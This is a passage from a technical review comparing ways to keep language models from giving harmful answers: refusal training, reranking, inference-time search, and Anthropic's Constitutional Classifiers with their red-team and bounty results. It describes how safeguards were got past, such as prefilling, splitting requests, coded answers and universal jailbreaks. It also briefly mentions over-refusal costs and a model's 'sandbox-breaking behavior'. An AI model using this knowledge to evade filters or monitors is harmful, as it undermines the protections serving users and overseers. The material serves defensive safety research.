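Reranking also exploits errors, but the number of candidates it is practical to generate limits how far it can go. The bound given earlier was 1.84 nats for 16 candidates. By the same formula, training that moves a generator 10 nats takes it as far from the original model as choosing the best of about 60,000 candidates. Bai and colleagues say their training runs typically stayed below 100 nats. They also found that for much of training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. They suggest that training in this range may behave much like selecting among answers the original model could already give. If so, training can go much further than reranking in the same direction, towards both better answers and overrated ones.

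To fix this, they collected new comparisons of answers from the latest generators and retrained everything about once a week for roughly five weeks. The preference model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the earliest generators, 70% on those from the reranking system, and 67% on those from the latest models. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so reranking is harder when the generator is already well trained. But the last set compared answers only on helpfulness, so accuracy on harmful answers may follow a different pattern.

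### Refusal training since 2025

These experiments used models that are now outdated, and refusal training has changed since. Several newer methods teach the generator to reason about safety before it answers. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 worked examples. The trained model first writes a short hidden summary of the answer it would give. It then checks the summary against a safety policy and either answers or refuses.

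Like an answer filter, the method relies on the fact that harm is often easier to recognise in an answer than in a disguised request. In effect, it teaches the generator to block its own harmful answers. Cao and colleagues trained a second version by reinforcement learning, using verdicts from the guard model Llama Guard as part of the reward.

The researchers compared both versions with blocking, in which Llama Guard screened the original model's answers. They used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, both in plain form and disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average safety scores for Llama 3.1 8B from two automatic graders that had no part in the training. A score of 1 is best.

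| System | StrongREJECT grader | HarmBench grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning on an earlier safety dataset | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Blocking with Llama Guard | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning to summarise and check | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| The same method with reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Blocking did about as well as the older kind of fine-tuning, and both versions of the new method did clearly better. The comparison was not entirely even, because the fine-tuning data included examples of three attack methods that also appeared in the test, while Llama Guard had no such preparation. On the StrongREJECT grader's scores, the fine-tuned model led blocking by an average of 0.17 on attacks that used those methods and 0.08 on the three attacks that were new to it. Blocking did slightly better against GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates.

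Cao and colleagues also used Llama Guard itself as a grader. It judged 22% of the responses from the blocking system unsafe, even though the same model had already screened them. The two verdicts must have been based on different text, most likely because the filter received the disguised request and the grader received the plain one. If so, the disguise worked on the filter as well as the generator. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, did no better. It scored 0.57 on two of the attacks, where the fine-tuned generator scored 0.93.

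Selection still helps after this kind of training. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also taught Llama 3.1 8B to reason about risks, using examples from a search over the model's own chains of reasoning. Training raised the model's safety score on jailbroken StrongREJECT requests from 0.41 to 0.88. They also used data from the same search trees to train a reward model, which guided the choice among answers at serving time. Beam search, which keeps the most promising partial answers at each step, raised the score further to 0.94, and best-of-N added about as much.

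Training thus produced most of the improvement, but selection removed about half of the remaining shortfall. Selection helped even though its scorer was built from much the same data as the training, so any errors they shared did not eliminate the benefit. An independent scorer might have helped more, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one. They also did not apply selection to the original model, so their results don't show which method works better.

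Researchers have since applied newer training methods to much larger models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters with separate rewards for spotting a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and the answer consistent, and offering useful advice. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score across several safety tests rose from 44% to 93%. Their main comparisons were with other training methods and other companies' models, not with a filter or a reranker.

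Selection alone looks weaker in recent work, although the evidence is indirect. *Saffron-1* (2025) tested methods that search for a safe answer at serving time, with Llama 3 8B generating answers and a small version of Llama Guard scoring them. The attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on one set of harmful requests. The paper's own search method cut this to 41%, and best-of-N did worse.

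None of these experiments repeats the one from 2022, which compared 16 reranked answers with a newly trained version of the same generator, so they don't directly overturn its finding that reranking is harder to attack than training. That finding probably doesn't hold against training on safety reasoning, which beat blocking by a wide margin and reached high scores before any selection. Sparrow's finding that training and selection work best together has held up better, since *STAIR* also got its best scores by combining them. Most of this evidence comes from automatic graders and from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Tests of classifiers in public products, covered in a later section, involve much stronger generators and more determined attackers.

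### Where the cost falls

Ganguli et al. and Glaese et al. describe the same trade-off. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once but adds none per answer, while reranking needs no training of the generator but multiplies the compute for every answer. Suppose a training run writes 500,000 answers, close to the number of prompts that Bai et al. used, and each takes ten times as much compute as an ordinary answer (an invented figure) because of the scoring and weight updates. Ranking 16 candidates adds 15 extra answers per request, so reranking would use more compute than training after about 330,000 requests, even without counting the compute for scoring the candidates. A popular service would pass that number quickly. This calculation leaves out the human comparisons because both methods need them to train the scorer.

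Reranking also takes time. Bai and colleagues raised their crowdworkers' pay after hearing that conversations with the reranking system were slower. The scorer also requires extra compute and memory, and in the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues it was as large as the generator. Glaese and colleagues reduced the extra memory by letting the generator and both reward models share most of their layers.

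Training a model to reason about safety can make it slower to answer ordinary questions, so the old rule that training adds no time at serving is less reliable. Cao and colleagues trained such a model from Qwen2.5 7B. It took 77 seconds on a set of maths problems, compared with 58 for the original, because it wrote a summary and a safety check first. A variant that skips these steps for ordinary questions took 62 seconds. On harmful requests, the trained model took 46 seconds and the original took 177, because the trained model refused briefly while the original wrote long harmful answers.

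Training can also make the generator worse at other tasks. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training lowered a reasoning model's average accuracy by 7.09% when the examples included reasoning, and by 30.91% when they were plain refusals. The plain refusals made the model safer, so developers had to trade accuracy for safety. Sun and colleagues largely avoided this loss by removing the part of each safety update that conflicted with reasoning ability. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% on general tests before safety training and 64.8% after.

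Selection can also be done once, during training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that draws several answers to each prompt and finds the prompts that the generator most often answers harmfully. The method then fine-tunes on those prompts, paired with the generator's own harmless answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs alone made the models refuse too much, so the method mixes in an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

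### Changing the policy and releasing the weights

A filter is easier to change than a generator. Developers can adjust its threshold without retraining, and some scorers can also take new instructions. Sparrow's rule model, for example, takes the rule as text input along with the conversation. A developer could therefore write a new rule in a sentence, but would need to test how accurately the model applies it.

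Retraining the generator has become faster since the weekly cycle of 2022. Cao and colleagues found that training on 500 examples made a model about as safe as training on the full 80,000, at least on the four types of request they tested. Sun and colleagues trained their smaller models for at most 160 steps on eight graphics processors, although their 671-billion-parameter model took 500 steps on 1,024 chips. For a small model, testing may well take longer than training. However, retraining can change any answer, including answers to harmless questions.

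Refusal training becomes the safer choice when a developer releases the weights, because users can leave out the filter. The training stays in the weights until someone changes them, but even changes that aren't meant to reduce safety can undo it. In *Safety Tax*, training a model to reason raised its harmfulness score from 16.7 to 60.4. Other people remove refusals on purpose, as with Dolphin, an uncensored model with 72 billion parameters that Cao and colleagues used to generate harmful answers for their safety training.

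## Can unsafe answers be ruled out without writing many full ones?

A developer who keeps the weights on a server can choose among answers, but each candidate takes computation. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, each answer has 500, and the scorer is an eighth of the generator's size. For best-of-16, the generator reads the prompt once and writes 8,000 tokens. The scorer then reads the prompt with each of the 16 answers, for a total of 11,200 tokens. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so this reading takes as much computation as 1,400 generator tokens. The total is equivalent to 9,600 generator tokens, nearly 14 times the 700 needed for a single unchecked answer. Using the same scorer to check a single answer and block it if unsafe would add only an eighth to those 700.

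The wait, however, hardly depends on N if the hardware can write all the answers in parallel, as Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. In their tests, one H100 graphics processor could hold 120 answers at once, so 480 answers needed either four processors or four times as long. But the user sees nothing until the server has finished and scored every answer, whereas public systems that check a single answer as it streams can show text immediately.

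### Stopping weak candidates early

Most candidate answers won't be chosen, so a server can save computation by stopping some of them early. Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, relies on answers taking up more memory as they get longer. A processor with room for 120 full answers could hold about 4,800 answers at a fortieth of their full length, ignoring the memory the prompt uses.

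The server therefore starts with far more candidates than it could finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores every unfinished answer, and the server drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The others continue until memory fills up again. After the last round, the server sends the finished answer with the highest score.

Early stopping also helps with only 16 candidates. If the server drops the worse half after 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, the generator writes 3,100 tokens instead of 8,000. The scorer still reads 11,200 tokens because it reads 30 partial texts instead of 16 full ones. The total falls from 9,600 to 4,700, and scoring's share of it rises from 15% to 30%.

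With Llama 3 8B as the generator, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo, which played no part in the selection, compare the answers. Averaged over three generators, it preferred speculative rejection to best-of-120 66% of the time and best-of-3,840 to best-of-120 63% of the time, although best-of-3,840 did better than speculative rejection with Mistral 7B. The savings were smaller for the instruction-trained version of Llama, whose shorter answers left fewer chances to stop early. These experiments used general preference models and ordinary instructions, so they show that early stopping preserves quality but don't measure harm.

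### Why a partial answer is harder to judge

Reward models usually learn from complete answers. Scoring an answer from its opening requires predicting the rest, which can still change direction. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to steal money from someone's bank account. An answer that opened by condemning the idea scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 when finished. Another, which opened by describing how hackers start, scored −1.88 early on and −0.50 when finished. The early scores ranked these two answers correctly, but an answer that begins with how hackers work could go on to explain how to protect an account.

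In one set of 1,000 answers, applying the ideal score cut-off after 256 tokens would have kept the best answer and saved 85.5% of the tokens. This cut-off can't be known in advance because it depends on which answer turns out best. With a fixed rule, the risk of losing the best answer depends on how closely early and final scores agree. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, dropping the lower-scoring half of 16 unfinished answers loses the best one about 16% of the time, compared with about 3% at a correlation of 0.8.

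Discarding the answer that would have scored highest matters little for safety if another harmless answer survives. A surviving answer that turns harmful after its last check is a worse problem, so the server also needs to score the finished text. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the expected final score from any point in an answer. In reinforcement learning, such a predictor is called a value function.

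### Guiding the answer token by token

A value function can also influence which token comes next. Let $s$ be the prompt and the answer so far, $a$ a possible next token, and "pass" the event that the finished answer passes the safety check. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s, \text{pass}) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{pass} \mid s)}$$

Suppose the generator starts its answer with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time. If 20% of the "Sure" answers and all of the "Sorry" answers would pass, the formula lowers the probability of "Sure" to 32% and raises that of "Sorry" to 68%.

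If the server knew these probabilities exactly and chose every token this way, users would get the same mix of answers as under unlimited resampling, but the generator would write only one answer per request. The harm rate would also be the same, two in three on the earlier attack prompt, because guidance doesn't correct the scorer's misses.

In practice, another model has to estimate the probabilities, and checking every possible token takes a lot of computation. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) build on a coarser version of controlled decoding that they credit to Mudgal and colleagues (2023). The generator writes several short blocks of text, the server keeps those with the best scores, and the generator continues from there. With 16 candidate blocks of 50 tokens at each step, a 500-token answer requires 8,000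 generated tokens, the same as best-of-16, but the server chooses ten times instead of once.

Scoring can take more compute than generating the text. If the scorer in this example reprocesses the prompt and the whole answer so far for each candidate, it processes 76,000 tokens, which takes as much compute as the generator uses for 9,500. A scorer that stores its earlier calculations avoids most of this extra processing.

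Other methods change the next-token probabilities without searching through candidates. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), SafeDecoding compares the generator's probabilities with those of a small safety expert and makes the safer tokens more likely. *SafeInfer* (2024) presents a related method that developers can combine with system prompts and fine-tuning.

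### Search against prefilling attacks

*Saffron-1*'s prefilling tests compared best-of-N with beam search and with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing one. Both work well for reasoning problems, but here they did worse than best-of-N with the same amount of computation. At about 90 trillion operations, the attack succeeded around 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search.

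When beam search considered four continuations of each partial answer instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Computation rose this much because an ordinary reward model has to run once for every continuation it scores. The scorer, Llama Guard 3 1B, was about an eighth of the generator's size, so scoring eight possible next tokens takes roughly as much computation as generating one, even if the scorer stores its earlier calculations. According to the paper, search on maths problems can often use a majority vote over final answers, but this doesn't work for open-ended requests.

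The paper's solution is a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single run. The researchers built it by fine-tuning Llama Guard on 4 million of its own scores for partial conversations. For each partial text, they trained only the score of the token that came next, because labelling the alternatives would have required running Llama Guard on each one. Tokens that never appeared in the training text have unreliable scores, so the search excludes them. On a scale from about −10 to 10, most of the new model's scores were within 1 of Llama Guard's.

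At each step, the search tries the likely next tokens for every partial answer and keeps the highest-scoring continuations. Partial answers that begin the same way share the stored calculations for that beginning. The table gives attack success rates when each method used about as much computation as best-of-32.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
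| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Search with the new reward model | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The new method was the most efficient of the four. To bring the attack's success rate down to about 40%, it needed around 60 trillion operations, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative. But even with 64 partial answers, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on HEx-PHI. Like plain reranking, these methods always return an answer, and the paper didn't test the obvious addition of blocking the final answer if its score is still bad.

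The generator also wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so the results provide little evidence about long answers that turn harmful later. In *STAIR*, beam search did about as well as best-of-N, although the generator and attacks were different, so these results don't show that beam search is always a poor choice for safety.

### What InferenceGuard guarantees

Ji and colleagues make a stronger claim for their method, InferenceGuard, which they say produces safe answers "almost surely". In probability theory, this means with probability one. The guarantee depends on a cost model that assigns a harm cost, never below zero, to each token in its context. If $C_t$ is the cost of token $t$, $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $d$ a fixed budget, an answer counts as safe when

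$$\sum_t \gamma^t C_t \le d$$

The method tracks how much of the safety budget remains. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, safety costs of 3, 4 and 5 leave 7, then 3, then −2, so the answer fails. In the theory, every answer that uses up its budget gets an infinite penalty, and a less helpful answer also has a higher cost. The optimal solution is the way of generating text with the lowest expected cost. The theorem states that if such a solution exists and its expected cost is finite, it keeps within the safety budget almost surely, because any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

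In this guarantee, "safe" means only that the cost model's total stays within the budget, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the model gives it a low enough cost. Ji and colleagues took this model from Dai and colleagues (2023), who had trained it for earlier safety work. Unlimited resampling with the same cost model gives the same guarantee, as long as the generator has some chance of writing an answer within the budget. InferenceGuard can add a more efficient way to find a helpful answer that passes.

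The theorem also describes an ideal solution, which the program only approximates. The program replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one and searches a limited number of blocks. When it can't get costs for partial answers, it uses a small network called a critic, which takes the generator's internal states and predicts the probability that the finished answer will stay within the budget. The search treats a block as promising if that probability is above 50%. If no candidate looks safe, the generator tries again, and at each position it excludes the tokens that the failed blocks had there.

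Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 3,400 test examples. All answers from Beaver-7B-v3, a generator that already had safety training, stayed within the budget of 10, as did 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. Both rates were the highest in the comparison, which included versions of best-of-N and beam search that also tracked the budget.

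These rates come from the same cost model that guided the search. By that model, a designer could raise Alpaca's score to 100% by replacing the 9% of answers over budget with a stock refusal. The budget also favours short answers, because the total cost can only rise as an answer gets longer. ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to choose each token, often stayed within the budget by writing very little, and its answers scored poorly on helpfulness. The researchers left jailbreaks to future work.

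### Adjusting the prompt instead of selecting answers

Saglam and Kalogerias change the input instead. A language model first converts each token in a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Their method adjusts these numbers until the model gives an answer with a low harm score. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each adjusted embedding is still the original one, so the text of the prompt stays the same.

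The generator first writes an answer of up to 128 tokens. OpenAI's moderation service scores it in 13 categories of harm, and the method uses the highest score. If this is below 0.1, the procedure stops. Otherwise it adds random noise to the embeddings to make eight altered copies of the prompt, and the generator answers each one. With $\Phi(X)$ as the harm score of the answer to embeddings $X$, $U_i$ as the noise in copy $i$, and $\mu$ as the size of the noise, the method estimates the direction in which harm increases:

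$$g = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

It then moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, limits how far they can turn from the original prompt, and starts again, for at most ten rounds.

Each full round takes nine answers and nine moderation scores, so the method can use more compute than best-of-16 on a difficult prompt. But the paper reports that only 218 of 2,000 adversarial prompts triggered any adjustment with Llama 3.1 8B, and those needed one step on average. If each of those 218 took exactly one step and a final check, the average across all 2,000 would be about two answers per prompt.

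After the adjustment, the moderation service flagged no answers to these prompts as harmful for four of the five generators. Without the adjustment, it flagged 218 answers from Llama and 165 from Qwen3 14B. Flagged answers from the smallest generator, Gemma 3 1B, fell from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the method strengthens a generator's existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

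The moderation service both guides the procedure and counts the failures, so a harmful answer that it misses gets through the procedure and isn't counted as a failure. The check also covers only the first 128 tokens. The researchers consider this enough because any harmful passage there raises the score, but a longer answer could turn harmful later.

It is also unclear how much the estimated direction matters. With Llama, the results barely changed when the number of noisy copies varied from 1 to 32, which suggests that even a crude change to the prompt is often enough. Noise alone isn't enough, since RESTA, an earlier defence that adds random noise and follows the majority of the noisy copies, reduced the flagged answers only from 218 to 199. Selecting the lowest-scoring of the nine answers might be enough, but the paper doesn't compare its method with best-of-N or resampling using the same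 moderation scores.

### Computation, access and independent judges

The methods differ in what they save and what they need from the generator.

| Method | Computation | Effect on waiting time | Access to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N full answers and N scorings | Small if all answers run in parallel | Finished answers only |
| Speculative rejection | Many beginnings, few full answers | Small, with pauses for scoring | Ability to pause and stop answers |
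| Search that scores all next tokens at once | One scorer run per partial answer per token | A scoring step for every token | Next-token probabilities and matching tokens |
| InferenceGuard | Several blocks at each step | A scoring step for every block | Internal states, if it uses the critic |
| Embedding adjustment | One answer if it passes, otherwise nine per full round | About 12 to 28 seconds for adjusted adversarial prompts | Input embeddings |

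A company that runs its own model can use any of these methods. Customers who reach the model through a public interface typically get only finished answers, so they can use only best-of-N, resampling and blocking. The reward model from *Saffron-1* works only with generators that use the same tokenizer, so a company that changes its tokenizer has to train a new reward model.

The waiting times for embedding adjustment were measured on two A6000 graphics processors, and faster hardware would shorten them. Most of the time went on generating answers. On adversarial prompts, the moderation service took 1.7 of the 12.2 seconds with Llama and 2.9 of the 28.3 seconds with Qwen3. Saglam and Kalogerias's own measurements therefore don't support their claim that the delay from this service is the main bottleneck, and running the moderation model locally would help only a little.

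None of the three safety experiments clearly used an independent judge. The InferenceGuard and embedding adjustment experiments measured safety with the same score the methods had optimised, and *Saffron-1* doesn't name the judge behind its attack success rates. A fairer test would have people or an unrelated classifier grade the complete answers, and would compare each method with blocking and resampling, using the same scorer and the same amount of computation.

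## What do output classifiers add to refusal-trained models in public use?

Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break its blocking system, a harder test than any of these search methods received. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two harm classifiers that guard a refusal-trained Claude model. One screens the user's prompt, and the other screens the answer as the model generates it. Both check for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

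The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, because an untrained person who wants to build such a weapon needs correct, detailed answers at many steps and can't easily spot a wrong one. In the paper's illustrative model, an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time. This probably overstates the protection, because a real attacker can retry failed steps, and an attack that works on one step is more likely to work on the next.

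### From a written policy to a classifier

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a list of rules in plain language. The rules cover content to restrict, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as high-school chemistry. Without the rules on allowed content, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions about the same subjects.

A helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training, writes questions in every category of the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have the helpful-only model write new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. They fine-tune language models on these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger,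 a developer can edit the constitution and generate new data.

The input classifier classifies the whole prompt once. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not detect harm in coded text. After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the server stops the answer when this estimate crosses the threshold. The estimate is much like the value function that Sun and colleagues suggested for stopping weak candidates early.

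The server can't undo a decision to stop an answer, so the highest score so far determines whether it stops one. If a harmless answer scores 0.8 at its fortieth token and 0.1 at the end, a server with a threshold of 0.5 will already have cut it off. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the running maximum to match the label of the whole answer. Training on the maximum alone is unstable because the classifier learns from only one token per answer, so they begin with each token's own score and shift gradually to the maximum.

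### Tests by people and by software

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking an early prototype whose classifiers were both built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product.

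Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

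Refusal training stopped only an eighth of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model, while the two classifiers stopped about 96% of those that remained. Attack success rates were low to begin with because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The prototype's strict thresholds also helped the classifiers. A later version did even better on the same prompts while refusing about 1.7% of traffic, but nobody had designed attacks against it.

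The best-known result comes from another system, whose smaller classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test of this system on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that the researchers generated. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, whereas choosing among 16 answers in the earlier example took nearly 14 times the computation of a single answer.

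Refusal training looks much weaker in the automated test (86%) than against human attackers (14%) because the prompts were selected differently. For the automated test, the researchers removed prompts that failed against a helpful-only model, leaving only attacks that work unless a safeguard stops them. They kept such prompts in the sample from human attackers. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

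Blocking did much better here than in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where a general-purpose guard model only matched an older kind of fine-tuning. Anthropic's classifiers were trained on a single subject, with data full of disguised requests. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and more training data made the system harder to attack, so how much blocking helps depends heavily on the classifier.

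The automated test didn't show whether people could break a chemical-weapons filter, but a public demo did. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In a later summary, Anthropic attributed that jailbreak to a bug bounty, but it came from this demo, which also offered prizes, and not from the invited programme that tested the prototype. The demo was easier than real misuse because attackers could check their answers with an automatic grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

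### Judging an answer together with its conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two general weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could get past the input classifier by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, and past the output classifier by having the generator disguise its answer. Such disguises make the generator worse at its task. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. This gap suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

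The new design replaces the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then follows the answer in the context of that prompt. This makes it easier to recognise odd wording that would look innocent without the instruction that asked for it. The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model has to read the answers.

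They cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The cheap check can raise many false alarms, since a flag only leads to a closer look. In the final system this check is a linear probe, which reuses the generator's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. If $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

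$$z_t = \theta \cdot a_t + b$$

where the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ come from training. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

The probe learns from labels that apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful answer may open harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate such an opening as partly harmful. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token doesn't count for much, and then weight the training error at each position by

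$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If three positions in a harmful answer score −4, −3 and 4, the third gets 99.9% of the weight, and the probe pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, a single high score gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. That suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm ends the answer.

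When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it too. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a hypothetical cut-off of zero, the answer continues because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did, because the probe's errors were less like the classifier's. This fits Iyengar's finding that extra judges help only when they make different mistakes. But those attackers were targeting older systems, so the comparison doesn't show how well the probe resists someone trying to fool it.

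### What the savings and attack rates are measured against

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Compute (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
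|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's claim of a 40-fold reduction in computation compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Newer models and more efficient software account for part of it. The final system still adds very little computation, roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

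Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 chemical-weapons system, which had a different constitution and thresholds. Compared with the old pair in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more traffic than either intermediate system. The final system's rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges ended in a refusal. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the share of traffic lost to false alarms must be lower.

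The vulnerability counts are too small to rank all four systems. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if vulnerabilities occur independently, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, the average would be 1.7, so finding one is no evidence of improvement over that cascade. Pooling the three newer systems makes a stronger case for reading the whole exchange. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. However, the systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascades.

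Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The bounty for the cascade of two classifiers also produced no attack that matched an unguarded model's detail on all eight. But experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a bounty's failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

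### Narrow harms and harm in general

These results are about CBRN weapons and provide little evidence about fraud, harassment or self-harm. If one in every 100 harmful answers a service sends were about such weapons, a filter that removed 95% of those would cut the total number of harmful answers by less than 1%. The argument for the filter is that these few answers could do far more damage than the rest.

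Anthropic's current classifiers cover more subjects, which the company lists as cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The restriction on competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms, so a block in that category doesn't necessarily prevent harm to the public.

Most blocks may now concern cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the total covers only these two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, which neither paper on Constitutional Classifiers tested. Anthropic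 says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the fall in blocks can't confirm this, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block less.

To look for misuse more broadly, Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after answering. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that on Claude Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the classifier's labels were the reference, these figures don't show how many harmful conversations both it and Claude missed.

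According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, these assessments send conversations to reviewers and don't block anything. Their error rates are too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 93% of the flags would be false alarms. Blocking the flagged conversations would turn away about 1% of users, 20 times the share of queries that the final CBRN system refused.

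### After a block

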